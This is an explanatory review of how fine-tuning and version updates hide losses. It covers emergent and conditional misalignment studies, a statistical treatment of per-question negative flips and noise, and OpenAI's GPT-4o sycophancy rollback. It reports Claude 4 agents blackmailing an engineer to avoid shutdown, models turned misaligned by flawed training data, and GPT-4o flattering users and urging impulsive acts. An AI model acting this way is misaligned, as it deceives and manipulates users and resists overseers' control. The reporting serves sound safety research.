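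Smaller models can also become misaligned. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became significantly misaligned, although larger ones still did worse. This is less surprising, because the test included questions about harm and safety, which are close to the subject of the training data. Only seven of the 12 also became less truthful on TruthfulQA. After training on code, 15 runs showed either misalignment or a loss of truthfulness, and only five showed both. A developer who monitored just one of these would often have missed the other.

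Misalignment can nearly disappear on the standard questions but remain on other prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual eight questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. The rate was 25.0% when the prompt included an instruction to present answers as Python text, which made it look more like the training data. With the same instruction and only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rate was still 22.3%.

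These rates are averages over the eight questions. The average rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but on some questions misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then declined. Dubiński and colleagues trained extra copies to check that this wasn't noise.

In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. The 20% that involved fish contained poisonous ingredients. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Its score on TruthfulQA matched the original model's.

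### What causes it?

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) argue that the training brings out a persona the model had already learned. They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and each dataset caused broad misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. Correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. RL could also cause misalignment when it rewarded wrong answers, so whether it preserves safety, as it did in mathematics and coding, depends on which answers are rewarded.

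To look for a cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. These interventions are stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation alone.

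Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that training switches a model to a generally evil character. They measured how close 822 prompts were to the training data in the original model's hidden states. After training, prompts closer to that data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure probably overstates the relationship, because they averaged scores within groups of similar prompts and reported the layer with the best result. But models that were only told to act as an evil character showed no such pattern.

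They also looked for the internal direction that separates misaligned from aligned answers. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the direction after medical training was similar to the one after financial training (0.77, where 1 means identical) but unrelated to the one after training on insecure code (−0.04). Rewriting the same training content in a different form, such as turning medical advice into programming tasks, cut misalignment by about half on average.

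The two accounts may be compatible. They are based on different models, and a model could learn to play a bad character mainly in settings that resemble its training data. Dubiński and colleagues suggest something like this when they write of "conditional personas". Their fishing example is hard to explain if the model adopts the character everywhere.

Schreiber and Goldstein add that misalignment after training on insecure code tends to appear late. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, they found a checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the task and was not yet significantly misaligned, though some misalignment may have gone undetected. They found no such checkpoint after training on medical advice.

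It is also uncertain how easily the effect can be reversed. Wang and colleagues removed misalignment from their test results by training on about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reported a similarly quick recovery in its own experiments and attributed most of it to a difference in answer length between the two datasets. Dubiński and colleagues trained their insecure-code models on 10,000 harmless conversations, after which GPT-4o looked almost entirely aligned on the standard questions. With the Python instruction, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without it.

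A developer with accurate medical or legal data has little reason to expect emergent misalignment, given the results for correct advice and secure code. But real datasets contain mistakes, and Dubiński and colleagues found some conditional misalignment when only 5% of the data was insecure code. Every bad example in their artificial mixtures had the same kind of flaw, so the scattered errors in a real dataset may cause less misalignment.

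### When alignment training improves only the test

Training meant to make a model safer can produce the same misleading scores. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models, when acting as agents in fictional companies, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to correct this in Claude Sonnet 4. Three tests measured how often the model took an opportunity to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

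| Additional training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows show similarly good results, but the two models differed in Anthropic's broader automated audit, which used scenarios unlike the training data. Training on cases like the tests did not reduce misalignment in the audit, while the model trained on giving advice had the best overall result. The same gap appeared in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never committed blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more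 often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right generalises better than showing it the action. The first two training rows support this for the tests themselves, because the scenarios were similar and training on answers with more ethical reasoning gave far better results. The quality of the reasoning also mattered in the advice data. The misalignment rate rose from about 1% to 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave.

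The audit result is harder to attribute to reasons alone, because the advice data also changed the model's role from facing a dilemma to helping a person with one. The larger set of test-like scenarios also seems to have included ethical reasoning. A separate experiment gives better evidence that principles carry over. Anthropic trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

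Kutasov and colleagues don't claim to know why these methods work, and they tested mainly Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Their warning about measurement doesn't depend on the explanation. They consider it risky to train a model on cases like those in the test, because the model stops misbehaving on the test but remains about as likely to misbehave elsewhere, and the test no longer detects the problem.

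## What do comparisons question by question reveal, and how much of it is noise?

To find losses that a domain's average hides, researchers give the reference model and the new model the same questions and compare their results question by question. This nearly always finds some losses, even when the two models are identical, so it is hard to tell damage from chance.

### Counting negative flips

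Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied updates to image classifiers. They defined the negative flip rate as the share of test questions that the old model gets right and the new model gets wrong. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the old model answers question $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $a'_i$ be the same for the new model. With $N$ questions,

$$\mathrm{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : a_i = 1,\ a'_i = 0\,\}.$$

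The positive flip rate (PFR) counts the opposite case. Questions on which both models are right, or both wrong, cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other, so

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \mathrm{PFR} - \mathrm{NFR}.$$

The two accuracy scores therefore only loosely limit the number of flips. If accuracy rises from 70% to 72%, the negative flip rate can be anywhere from 0% to 28%.

Some later papers divide by the number of questions the reference model got right instead of by all questions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) does this when comparing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its successor Qwen3-8B on 3,000 questions from the MMLU-Pro exam. The newer model scored 2.1 points higher, but it got wrong 365 of the 1,245 questions the older model had answered correctly. About 428 questions went from wrong to right. The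 negative flip rate is 12.2% of all questions, or 29.3% of those the older model got right. The first rate can be compared with the change in accuracy, while users can see from the second how much of what used to work will now fail. Readers have to check which rate a paper reports.

Neither rate shows whether the number of flips is unusual, so Yan and colleagues also compare it with the number expected if the two models' mistakes were independent. The expected share of questions is the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate. For the two Qwen models, that would be about 23% of all questions, so the update caused roughly half as many negative flips as a switch to an unrelated model with the same score would.

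Some flips appear even between models trained in the same way. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those disagreements were negative flips, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on about one image in 20 without changing the accuracy.

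### Correcting for lucky guesses

Guessing also causes flips on multiple-choice tests, because a model that doesn't know the answer may guess correctly before fine-tuning and wrongly afterwards. Harmon and colleagues, who call negative flips forgetting and positive flips backward transfer, subtract an estimate of the flips caused by guessing. They assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among $k$ options.

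Suppose its accuracy is $a$. Every wrong answer is then a failed guess, and guesses fail $(k-1)/k$ of the time, so the model must have guessed on a share $(1-a)\,k/(k-1)$ of the questions. One guess in $k$ succeeds, which makes the share of lucky guesses

$$x = \frac{1-a}{k-1}.$$

For a chance flip, the model has to guess correctly before training and answer wrongly afterwards. Harmon and colleagues treat these as independent events and multiply their probabilities:

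$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,\bigl(1-a_{\text{after}}\bigr).$$

Corrected forgetting is the raw negative flip rate minus the rate expected from lucky guesses, or zero if the result is negative. In the paper's example, a model's accuracy drops from 80% to 70% on questions with four options. The paper puts raw forgetting at 10%, which assumes no positive flips, and corrected forgetting at about 6%. But the formula gives 8%. Lucky guesses before training come to 0.2/3, or 6.7%, and multiplying by the 30% of wrong answers afterwards gives 2% to subtract from the raw 10%.

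The independence assumption is a bigger problem than the slip in the example, because a model will tend to guess at the same difficult questions both times. For example, a model might score 80% before and after a training run that leaves its knowledge unchanged, knowing 73.3% of the answers and guessing at the rest. If it guesses afresh each time, it gets 6.7% of the questions right by luck before training and then gets three quarters of those wrong afterwards, a raw negative flip rate of 5%. The formula subtracts only 1.3%, leaving an apparent forgetting rate of 3.7% even though the model forgot nothing. Real models often prefer the same wrong option every time, which would produce fewer chance flips, so the true error could be smaller.

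### A map of losses in nearly 30 cases

Harmon and colleagues applied this measure to nearly 30 combinations of a model and a type of further training. They used 12 public benchmarks, which they split into almost 100 subjects. The table shows seven of the combinations. All figures are percentages of questions, corrected for guessing.

| Model | Further training | Lost, all | Gained, all | Lost, culture | Lost, knowledge | Lost, mathematics |
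|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | large body of code | 7.6 | 6.2 | 10.9 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | instruction following | 8.2 | 11.0 | 16.5 | 15.0 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | instruction following | 10.8 | 11.4 | 25.3 | 20.6 | 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B | reasoning | 5.4 | 10.3 | 15.7 | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| s1.1-32B | reasoning, small dataset | 3.9 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| OpenMath2-8B | mathematics, large dataset | 28.8 | 4.2 | 49.9 | 33.8 | 17.1 |
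| INTELLECT-2 (32B) | reasoning, by RL | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

They describe forgetting as low to moderate in most cases, and less than earlier research on continual learning had led them to expect. Larger models usually lost less. After instruction tuning, for example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost 8.5% and the 32-billion-parameter version 6.7%. The small net changes still hide larger gains and losses. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 11.4% and lost 10.8%, so anyone comparing only averages would conclude that instruction tuning had barely changed its knowledge.

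The spikes in culture and knowledge are less informative than the labels suggest. "Culture" consists of two tasks, judging whether sentences about sport are plausible and recommending films. "Knowledge" includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories. Harmon and colleagues also grouped tasks partly by similar trends in forgetting, which makes a spike in some group more likely. The losses may be real, but they are weak evidence that instruction tuning erases a model's knowledge of culture. OpenMath2 scored barely above chance on the culture tasks, which may be another case of a model no longer answering in the required form.

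INTELLECT-2 gives a rough idea of the noise in the table. Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training barely changed it, since it showed negligible gains even on the mathematics it was trained for. The 1.3% of questions it lost and the 1.4% it gained could therefore be mostly chance. A weaker model answers more questions inconsistently, so more of its answers would flip by chance. A loss of 4% or 5% in a small model is therefore hard to interpret without a rerun of the reference model.

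### Why one answer per question misleads

Some answers flip between right and wrong even when the model hasn't changed. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice on about 25,000 questions, with identical settings that always pick the most probable next token. The answers should in theory have matched exactly, but 1.3% of them flipped, although the average score moved by only 0.02 points. On different hardware or software, between 2.4% and 2.8% flipped. The cause is rounding. A computer gets slightly different sums when it adds the same numbers in a different order, and a tiny difference can change which of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities is chosen.

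Most deployed models also choose tokens partly at random, which causes many more flips. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) reports four runs of GPT-5.1 on 200 multiple-choice questions that call for a scientific simulator. On 59% of the questions, the model was right in some runs and wrong in others.

If an unchanged model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, the chance that it answers correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next is $p_i(1-p_i)$. This is 25% for a question the model gets right half the time, and 9% for one it gets right nine times in ten. The average of these values over all questions is the expected negative flip rate for an unchanged model.

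Testing each question only once can also miss a real loss. *AI is ready, but are the students* (2026) compares GPT-4 with GPT-5 on a 26-question physics test about reading graphs, with repeated attempts at each question. The average rose from 43% to 84%, but on one question the success rate fell from 81.6% to 40%, apparently because GPT-5 misread the graphs offered as answers. With one attempt per model, the chance of seeing GPT-4 right and GPT-5 wrong on that question would have been 0.816 × 0.6, or about 49%.

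### Two thousand questions, ten answers each

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tried to separate real changes from noise by asking each model every question ten times. The 2,000 questions came from MMLU-Pro, 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. The paper studied two updates, Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, using versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and collected 80,000 answers in total.

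To decide which changes were real, Cacioli borrowed the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has improved by more than the error in the questionnaire. For each question, the index is

$$\mathrm{RCI} = \frac{p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}}{S_{\text{diff}}},$$

where each $p$ is the share of the ten answers that were correct and $S_{\text{diff}}$ is the typical error in the difference. Cacioli estimated that error by splitting each set of ten answers into random halves and checking how well the halves agreed. An index above 1.96 counts as reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as reliable deterioration. The middle rows of the table leave out questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong.

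| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37.0 to 38.6 | 44.9 to 47.7 |
| Questions remaining | 952 | 652 |
| Reliably improved | 321 | 306 |
| Reliably deteriorated | 270 | 254 |
| Median size of a reliable change | 50 points | 90 points |
| Domain with more deterioration than improvement | physics | law |

Average scores rose for both Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, but more questions got worse than better in physics for Llama and in law for Qwen. For every question that got worse, only 0.66 improved in Llama's physics results and 0.80 in Qwen's law results. Both models improved in their other three domains. The two families also changed on different questions, with a correlation of only 0.11 between their indices.

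It is less certain how many of these changes are real. The Llama counts in the table add up to 591 of the 2,000 questions (30%), but the paper's figures for the full benchmark, and its median, use 426 (21%).

The index also uses one error margin for every question, which is too narrow for questions that a model gets right only some of the time. More than half of the questions produced the same result every time, so the average error is small, and a shift of two answers in ten counts as reliable for both families. But if a model gets a question right half the time, its scores on two sets of ten attempts will differ by two or more about 50% of the time, even if the model hasn't changed. At a success rate of 90%, this still happens about a quarter of the time. Cacioli acknowledges the single margin and reports that separate margins by difficulty flagged even more changes, but this doesn't resolve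 the problem for questions near 50%. The largest shifts are much less likely to be noise, and for Qwen the typical reliable change was nine answers in ten.

Regression to the mean accounts for another part of the pattern. Among questions that Llama 3 had mostly got wrong, 163 improved and none deteriorated, while among those it had mostly got right, 105 deteriorated and none improved. A question with an unusually low or high score the first time tends to score closer to the average the second time. The exclusion rule strengthens this effect, because a question that the old model always got wrong stays in the analysis only if the new model got it right at least once. But regression to the mean can't explain why physics fell for Llama and law for Qwen. If the two versions were equally good at physics, chance would produce about as many improvements as deteriorations there. In a chi-squared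 test, the mix of outcomes differed between domains by more than chance for both families (p < 0.001).

Cacioli also compared the method with ordinary testing, in which each Llama version answered every question once with the most probable tokens. Ordinary testing missed 179 (42%) of the 425 changes that were reliable according to the index. It detected 329 changes, of which 83 (25%) were unreliable by the same measure. The paper's summary describes this 25% as a share of unchanged questions, but the 83 are only about 5% of those questions. The 42% and 25% figures both depend on treating the index as correct, and it is lenient.

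### Fisher's test and the permutation null

Fisher's exact test is a stricter way to judge one question. It holds the total number of correct answers fixed and calculates how often dividing them at random between the two models would produce a split at least as lopsided as the real one. Researchers usually call a result significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 0.05. With ten answers per model, a fall from nine correct to four isn't significant (p = 0.06), but a fall from nine to three is (p = 0.02). With only one answer per model, no result can be significant.

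A permutation null applies the same idea to a whole procedure. Researchers pool the 20 answers to each question, split them at random into two sets of ten, and count how many "reliable" changes the procedure finds. Repeating this perhaps 1,000 times shows how many changes noise alone would produce. Xu and Wu did this for three commercial models in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026).

Cacioli also ran a permutation test. For Qwen3, 95% of the shuffles produced fewer than 299 changes in one direction. The model's 306 improvements exceeded that limit but its 254 deteriorations did not, so the test gives no evidence that its losses were more than chance. For Llama, both counts exceeded the limit of 229.

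However, this test seems to have swapped whole sets of ten answers between versions instead of shuffling the individual answers. Swapping sets keeps the number of changed questions the same and randomises only the direction of each change. The published limits fit this reading, since deciding each direction by coin toss would give a limit of about 299 for 560 changes and about 230 for 426. If the test did swap whole sets, improvement and deterioration could never both exceed the limit. They do for Llama only because the observed counts add up to 591. The test would then show whether gains outnumbered losses, but not how many of either were noise.

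### How many questions does a domain need?

A developer who wants to know whether law got worse is usually less interested in single questions than in the law score. The simplest calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions. If both models have an accuracy of about $a$ on $n$ questions each, the 95% margin on the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2a(1-a)}{n}} .$$

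At 70% accuracy with 100 questions, this is about 13 points. A drop of ten points would be within the margin.

Running both models on the same questions usually gives a narrower margin of error, because some questions are easy for both models and some are hard for both. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If these make up a share $f$ of the $n$ questions and the true change in accuracy is close to zero, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{f/n}$.

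| Questions in the domain | Different questions, 70% accuracy | Same questions, 20% flips | Same questions, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.7 points | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| 500 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 2,000 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The usual test for such paired results is McNemar's, from 1947. Kübler and colleagues use an exact, one-sided version. If the models are equally good, each flip is as likely to be positive as negative. With $b$ negative and $c$ positive flips, the p-value is therefore the chance of at least $b$ heads in $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin.

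In the invented example, the model fine-tuned on mathematics scored 15 points lower on 100 law questions. If 20 answers went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, the p-value is 0.002. If 30 went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, the drop is the same but the p-value is about 0.02. The Romanian retriever that Mușetoiu fine-tuned on support tickets ranked the correct document first on eight fewer of 126 document queries. If it lost eight first places and gained none, the p-value would be 0.004, but with 20 losses and 12 gains it would be 0.11. The published totals don't show how many there were of each, so developers who want others to be able to judge a drop should publish both counts.

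On a small test, even a sizeable gap between two models can be noise. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes a comparison in which Claude Opus 5 solved 28 problems and Opus 4.8 solved 24. Their results differed on eight problems, of which Opus 5 solved six and Opus 4.8 solved two, giving a two-sided p-value of 0.29. When the researchers repeated two comparisons between Claude versions with newly generated answers, only one of the original gaps remained.

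Large tests can detect very small declines. Kübler and colleagues studied compressed models, but the same calculation applies to fine-tuned ones. One version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that stored its working memory less precisely lost 0.79 points over about 25,000 questions, with a p-value of 0.00002. Its flip rate was 9.0%, but another compressed version had a flip rate of 8.7% and no measurable loss. A high flip rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a model's answers have become worse on average.

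When a benchmark has few questions, a non-significant result is only weak evidence that the score didn't drop. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the law score by five percentage points, and 20% of the answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With 100 questions, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the drop only about 30% of the time. A developer would need about 500 questions to detect it 80% of the time.

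These tests also don't measure how much the result would vary between training runs, as it did for Fraser and colleagues. A significant drop shows that this copy of the model is worse than the reference model. A researcher needs several copies, trained separately, to attribute the drop to the training method.

### Testing many domains at once

Breaking results down by domain or question raises the risk of false alarms, because each extra test can produce one. If a model hasn't changed and a developer tests 14 independent domains at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Testing 2,000 individual questions the same way could produce up to about 100 false alarms.

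The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 14 domains each p-value must be below 0.0036. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it makes real drops harder to detect. In the law example, the developer would need about 1,000 questions in each domain instead of 500 to keep an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop.

A less strict approach is to limit the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged results that are false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest. With $m$ tests and a limit of 5%, it finds the last p-value that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/$m$, then flags that result and all those before it. Suppose the four smallest of 14 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.03, and the others are above 0.05. The limits for these four are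 0.0036, 0.0071, 0.0107 and 0.0143, so the procedure flags the first two domains. The Bonferroni correction would flag only the first. For a developer who can follow up each warning with more questions, missing fewer drops is probably worth a few false alarms.

Pooling the flips from every domain into one test avoids the problem of many tests, but gains in one domain can offset losses in another, as they do in an average. Kübler and colleagues therefore add a test of the worst domain that corrects for choosing it because it was the worst. One lightly compressed Llama model lost only 0.11 points overall, and the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21. The worst-domain test gave 0.014, which suggests that at least one benchmark declined. They count a model as degraded if any of their three tests gives a p-value below 0.05, which can raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%, so this result alone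 is a reason to retest that benchmark.

### Can anyone predict which questions will flip?

A reliable way to predict negative flips would let a company send risky requests to the old model or to a person. Yan and colleagues looked for one in image classifiers. A group of models tended to give uncertain predictions for images that flipped, but also for many that didn't.

Sheng and Lu tested a wider range of signals on five updates to open models, with questions from multiple-choice exams, mathematics and programming. Some signals measure how confident one version is in its answer. Others measure how far the two versions differ, for example in the probability they give to the same text. Sheng and Lu scored each signal by how often it ranks a random negative flip as riskier than a random question that didn't flip. A perfect signal scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

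On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85 as a predictor of negative flips, but only on questions the old model had answered correctly, which a deployed system cannot identify. On all questions, the score dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63, because low confidence also marks questions that both versions get wrong. A measure of how far the two versions' answer probabilities diverged did almost perfectly on the questions the old model got right, but this is close to circular, because any different answer to those questions is a negative flip.

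Confidence was less useful for harder mathematics and for code, where a model can write a fluent program that fails its tests. On 5,000 harder mathematics problems, adding a measure of how differently the two versions rated the new answer improved predictions for three of the five updates. On code, the same measure helped with some updates and hurt with others, and the smaller of the two code tests had only 10 to 17 flips per update. Flips were not simply the questions the old model was unsure about, since its confidence predicted them fairly well on MMLU-Pro but hardly better than chance on the smaller code test.

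Sheng and Lu also simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model in three cases. The best result was for an update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, where this repaired 29% of the negative flips on the code test and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two cases, the switch lost at least as many correct new answers as it repaired flips. Combining signals seldom beat the best single signal, which varied with the task and the update. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a company choosing in advance would probably do worse. They also counted flips from one answer per version, and some may disappear if each model answers the question ten times.

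## What happened when deployed models were updated on good average results?

Companies that build software on a commercial language model eventually have to switch versions, because developers retire old ones. Switching can be as simple as changing the model's name in the code. When deciding whether to switch, companies often check whether the benchmark averages have gone up. Xu and Wu measured what those averages leave out in three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

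### Nine hundred questions, fifty answers each

The study used 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad mathematics problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and all 300 prompts in IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. Each model answered every one of these 50 times between 30 July and 13 August 2026, for a total of 135,000 answers. The requests sent to each model were identical except for the model name.

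Xu and Wu counted a question as reliably better or worse if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

| Update | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
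| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

All three averages rose from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The newer model did reliably better on 92 of the 900 questions and reliably worse on 56. A company that looked only at the averages would have switched without knowing that some requests had become much less likely to work.

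The result also depends on which version a company is replacing. On the mathematics problems, a company that moved from GPT-5.5 to Sol would see its average score fall by 4.1 points, with reliably worse results on 15% of the problems. A company that skipped GPT-5.5 and moved to Sol from an earlier version would see its average rise by 3.2 points, with reliably worse results on 5% of the problems.

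These losses are better supported than the ones Cacioli counted in smaller open models, because at least 95% of the shuffles in Xu and Wu's permutation null produced no reliable changes. The exact percentages still depend on the 20-point threshold. With a 25-point threshold, the share of questions that got worse between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 drops only slightly on SuperGPQA and IFBench, but it halves on Omni-MATH, from six problems to three.

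Testing each question once would have missed most of the losses. Across the nine comparisons in the table, Xu and Wu found 202 cases in which the answers to a question got reliably worse. To see what a single test would show, they picked one of each version's 50 answers to each question at random. These single answers went from right to wrong in only 87 of the 202 cases. They also went from right to wrong in 88 other cases, including eight in which the answers had reliably improved.

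### Strict and loose scoring

IFBench uses programs to check whether an answer meets the instructions, and it gives two scores. Strict scoring checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring repeats the checks after a fixed clean-up of surface formatting. For example, if the answer must begin with a certain word and the model puts that word in bold, the answer might fail the strict check and pass the loose one.

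The strict score fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to Sol, while the loose score fell by only 0.04. Sol therefore followed the instructions about as often as GPT-5.5 when small formatting errors were ignored. GPT-5.5 lost 5.1 points when the scoring was strict instead of loose, slightly less than the 6.3 points GPT-5.4 lost, but Sol lost 9.0.

Sol scores 2.0 points lower than GPT-5.4 under strict scoring but about 0.7 points higher under loose scoring. The strict score matters more to a company whose software parses the answers. The percentages of IFBench requests in the table use strict scoring, so some of the requests that got worse probably wouldn't matter to a user who tolerates small differences in format.

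### Subjects with very few questions

SuperGPQA sorts its questions by subject, and the 500 in the study are spread very unevenly across 13 subjects. The table shows average scores in six of them.

| Subject | Questions | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 180 | 62.8 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| Engineering | 135 | 66.5 | 70.3 | 70.3 |
| Medicine | 57 | 71.3 | 68.1 | 74.4 |
| History | 16 | 65.1 | 84.2 | 82.9 |
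| Law | 6 | 37.3 | 61.3 | 55.3 |
| Military science | 4 | 54.5 | 27.0 | 43.0 |

GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 in only two subjects, medicine and military science. The military science score fell 27.5 points, but the subject had only four questions, so one question going from always right to always wrong would lower the score by 25 points. Asking each question 50 times gives a precise success rate for those four questions but very little information about others in the subject. The 24-point rise in law, from six questions, is equally weak evidence that GPT-5.5 knows more law.

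The 3.2-point fall in medicine amounts to fewer than two questions out of 57. That is too few to conclude that GPT-5.5 was worse at medicine, but a company that sells medical software would have good reason to run a larger medical test before switching. A company that looked only at the overall gain of 2.3 points would not know to do so.

The breakdown by difficulty is more informative because the groups are larger. From GPT-5.4 to Sol, scores rose by 8.4 points on the 156 questions that SuperGPQA labels easy, by 2.7 points on the 204 of middle difficulty, and by 0.1 points on the 140 hard ones. The 3.8-point average gain therefore came mostly from easy questions, and a user asking hard ones would have seen almost no benefit.

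### Longer answers, and the limits of the study

Averages can also hide an increase in cost. Companies usually pay for each token, and on IFBench the median request used 13% more tokens with Sol than with GPT-5.5. At the 95th percentile, which only one request in 20 exceeds, the increase was 68%. Xu and Wu quote Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who said in July 2026 that before launching Sol, the team had focused on average and median usage and missed cases in which usage was much higher.

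The percentages of changed questions are probably higher than most companies would find in their own work, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models' scores had room to rise or fall. They tried 30 questions from each of 11 candidate benchmarks, asking each question ten times. A benchmark qualified if, on at least 35% of its questions, one or more of the models scored between 10% and 90%. From each category, they used the benchmark with the highest share of such questions. MMLU-Pro, the exam that many of the fine-tuning studies use, had only two out of 30. This selection suits a study of change, since a question that every model always gets right can't show any, but the results don't measure the share of all requests that an update breaks.

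The study also covers only one company's models, three benchmarks and one setting for how long the models reason. Each request stood alone, so the study can't show what happens in a long conversation. Xu and Wu cite a test closer to ordinary business use, in which the data company Toloka ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on 711 workflows and found that results on some individual tasks had got worse.

The study also doesn't show why any answer changed, because it compares finished products, and OpenAI may have changed much more than the fine-tuning between versions. The results are good evidence that a higher average can come with many real losses, but they can't show that specialised training caused those losses.

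### GPT-4o: a fault that no test measured

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

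OpenAI trains such an update with SFT and then with RL on several reward signals. Its developers test many small changes separately and then combine them. This time they combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new reward probably made the sycophancy worse, since people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

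The update then went through the usual review. Results were generally good on fixed datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and other areas. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. The users given the new version seemed to like it.

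Some of the expert testers who talk with each new OpenAI model before release felt that this one was slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because users in the A/B test had responded well, and it later called this the wrong decision.

None of the release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not made that work part of the release process.

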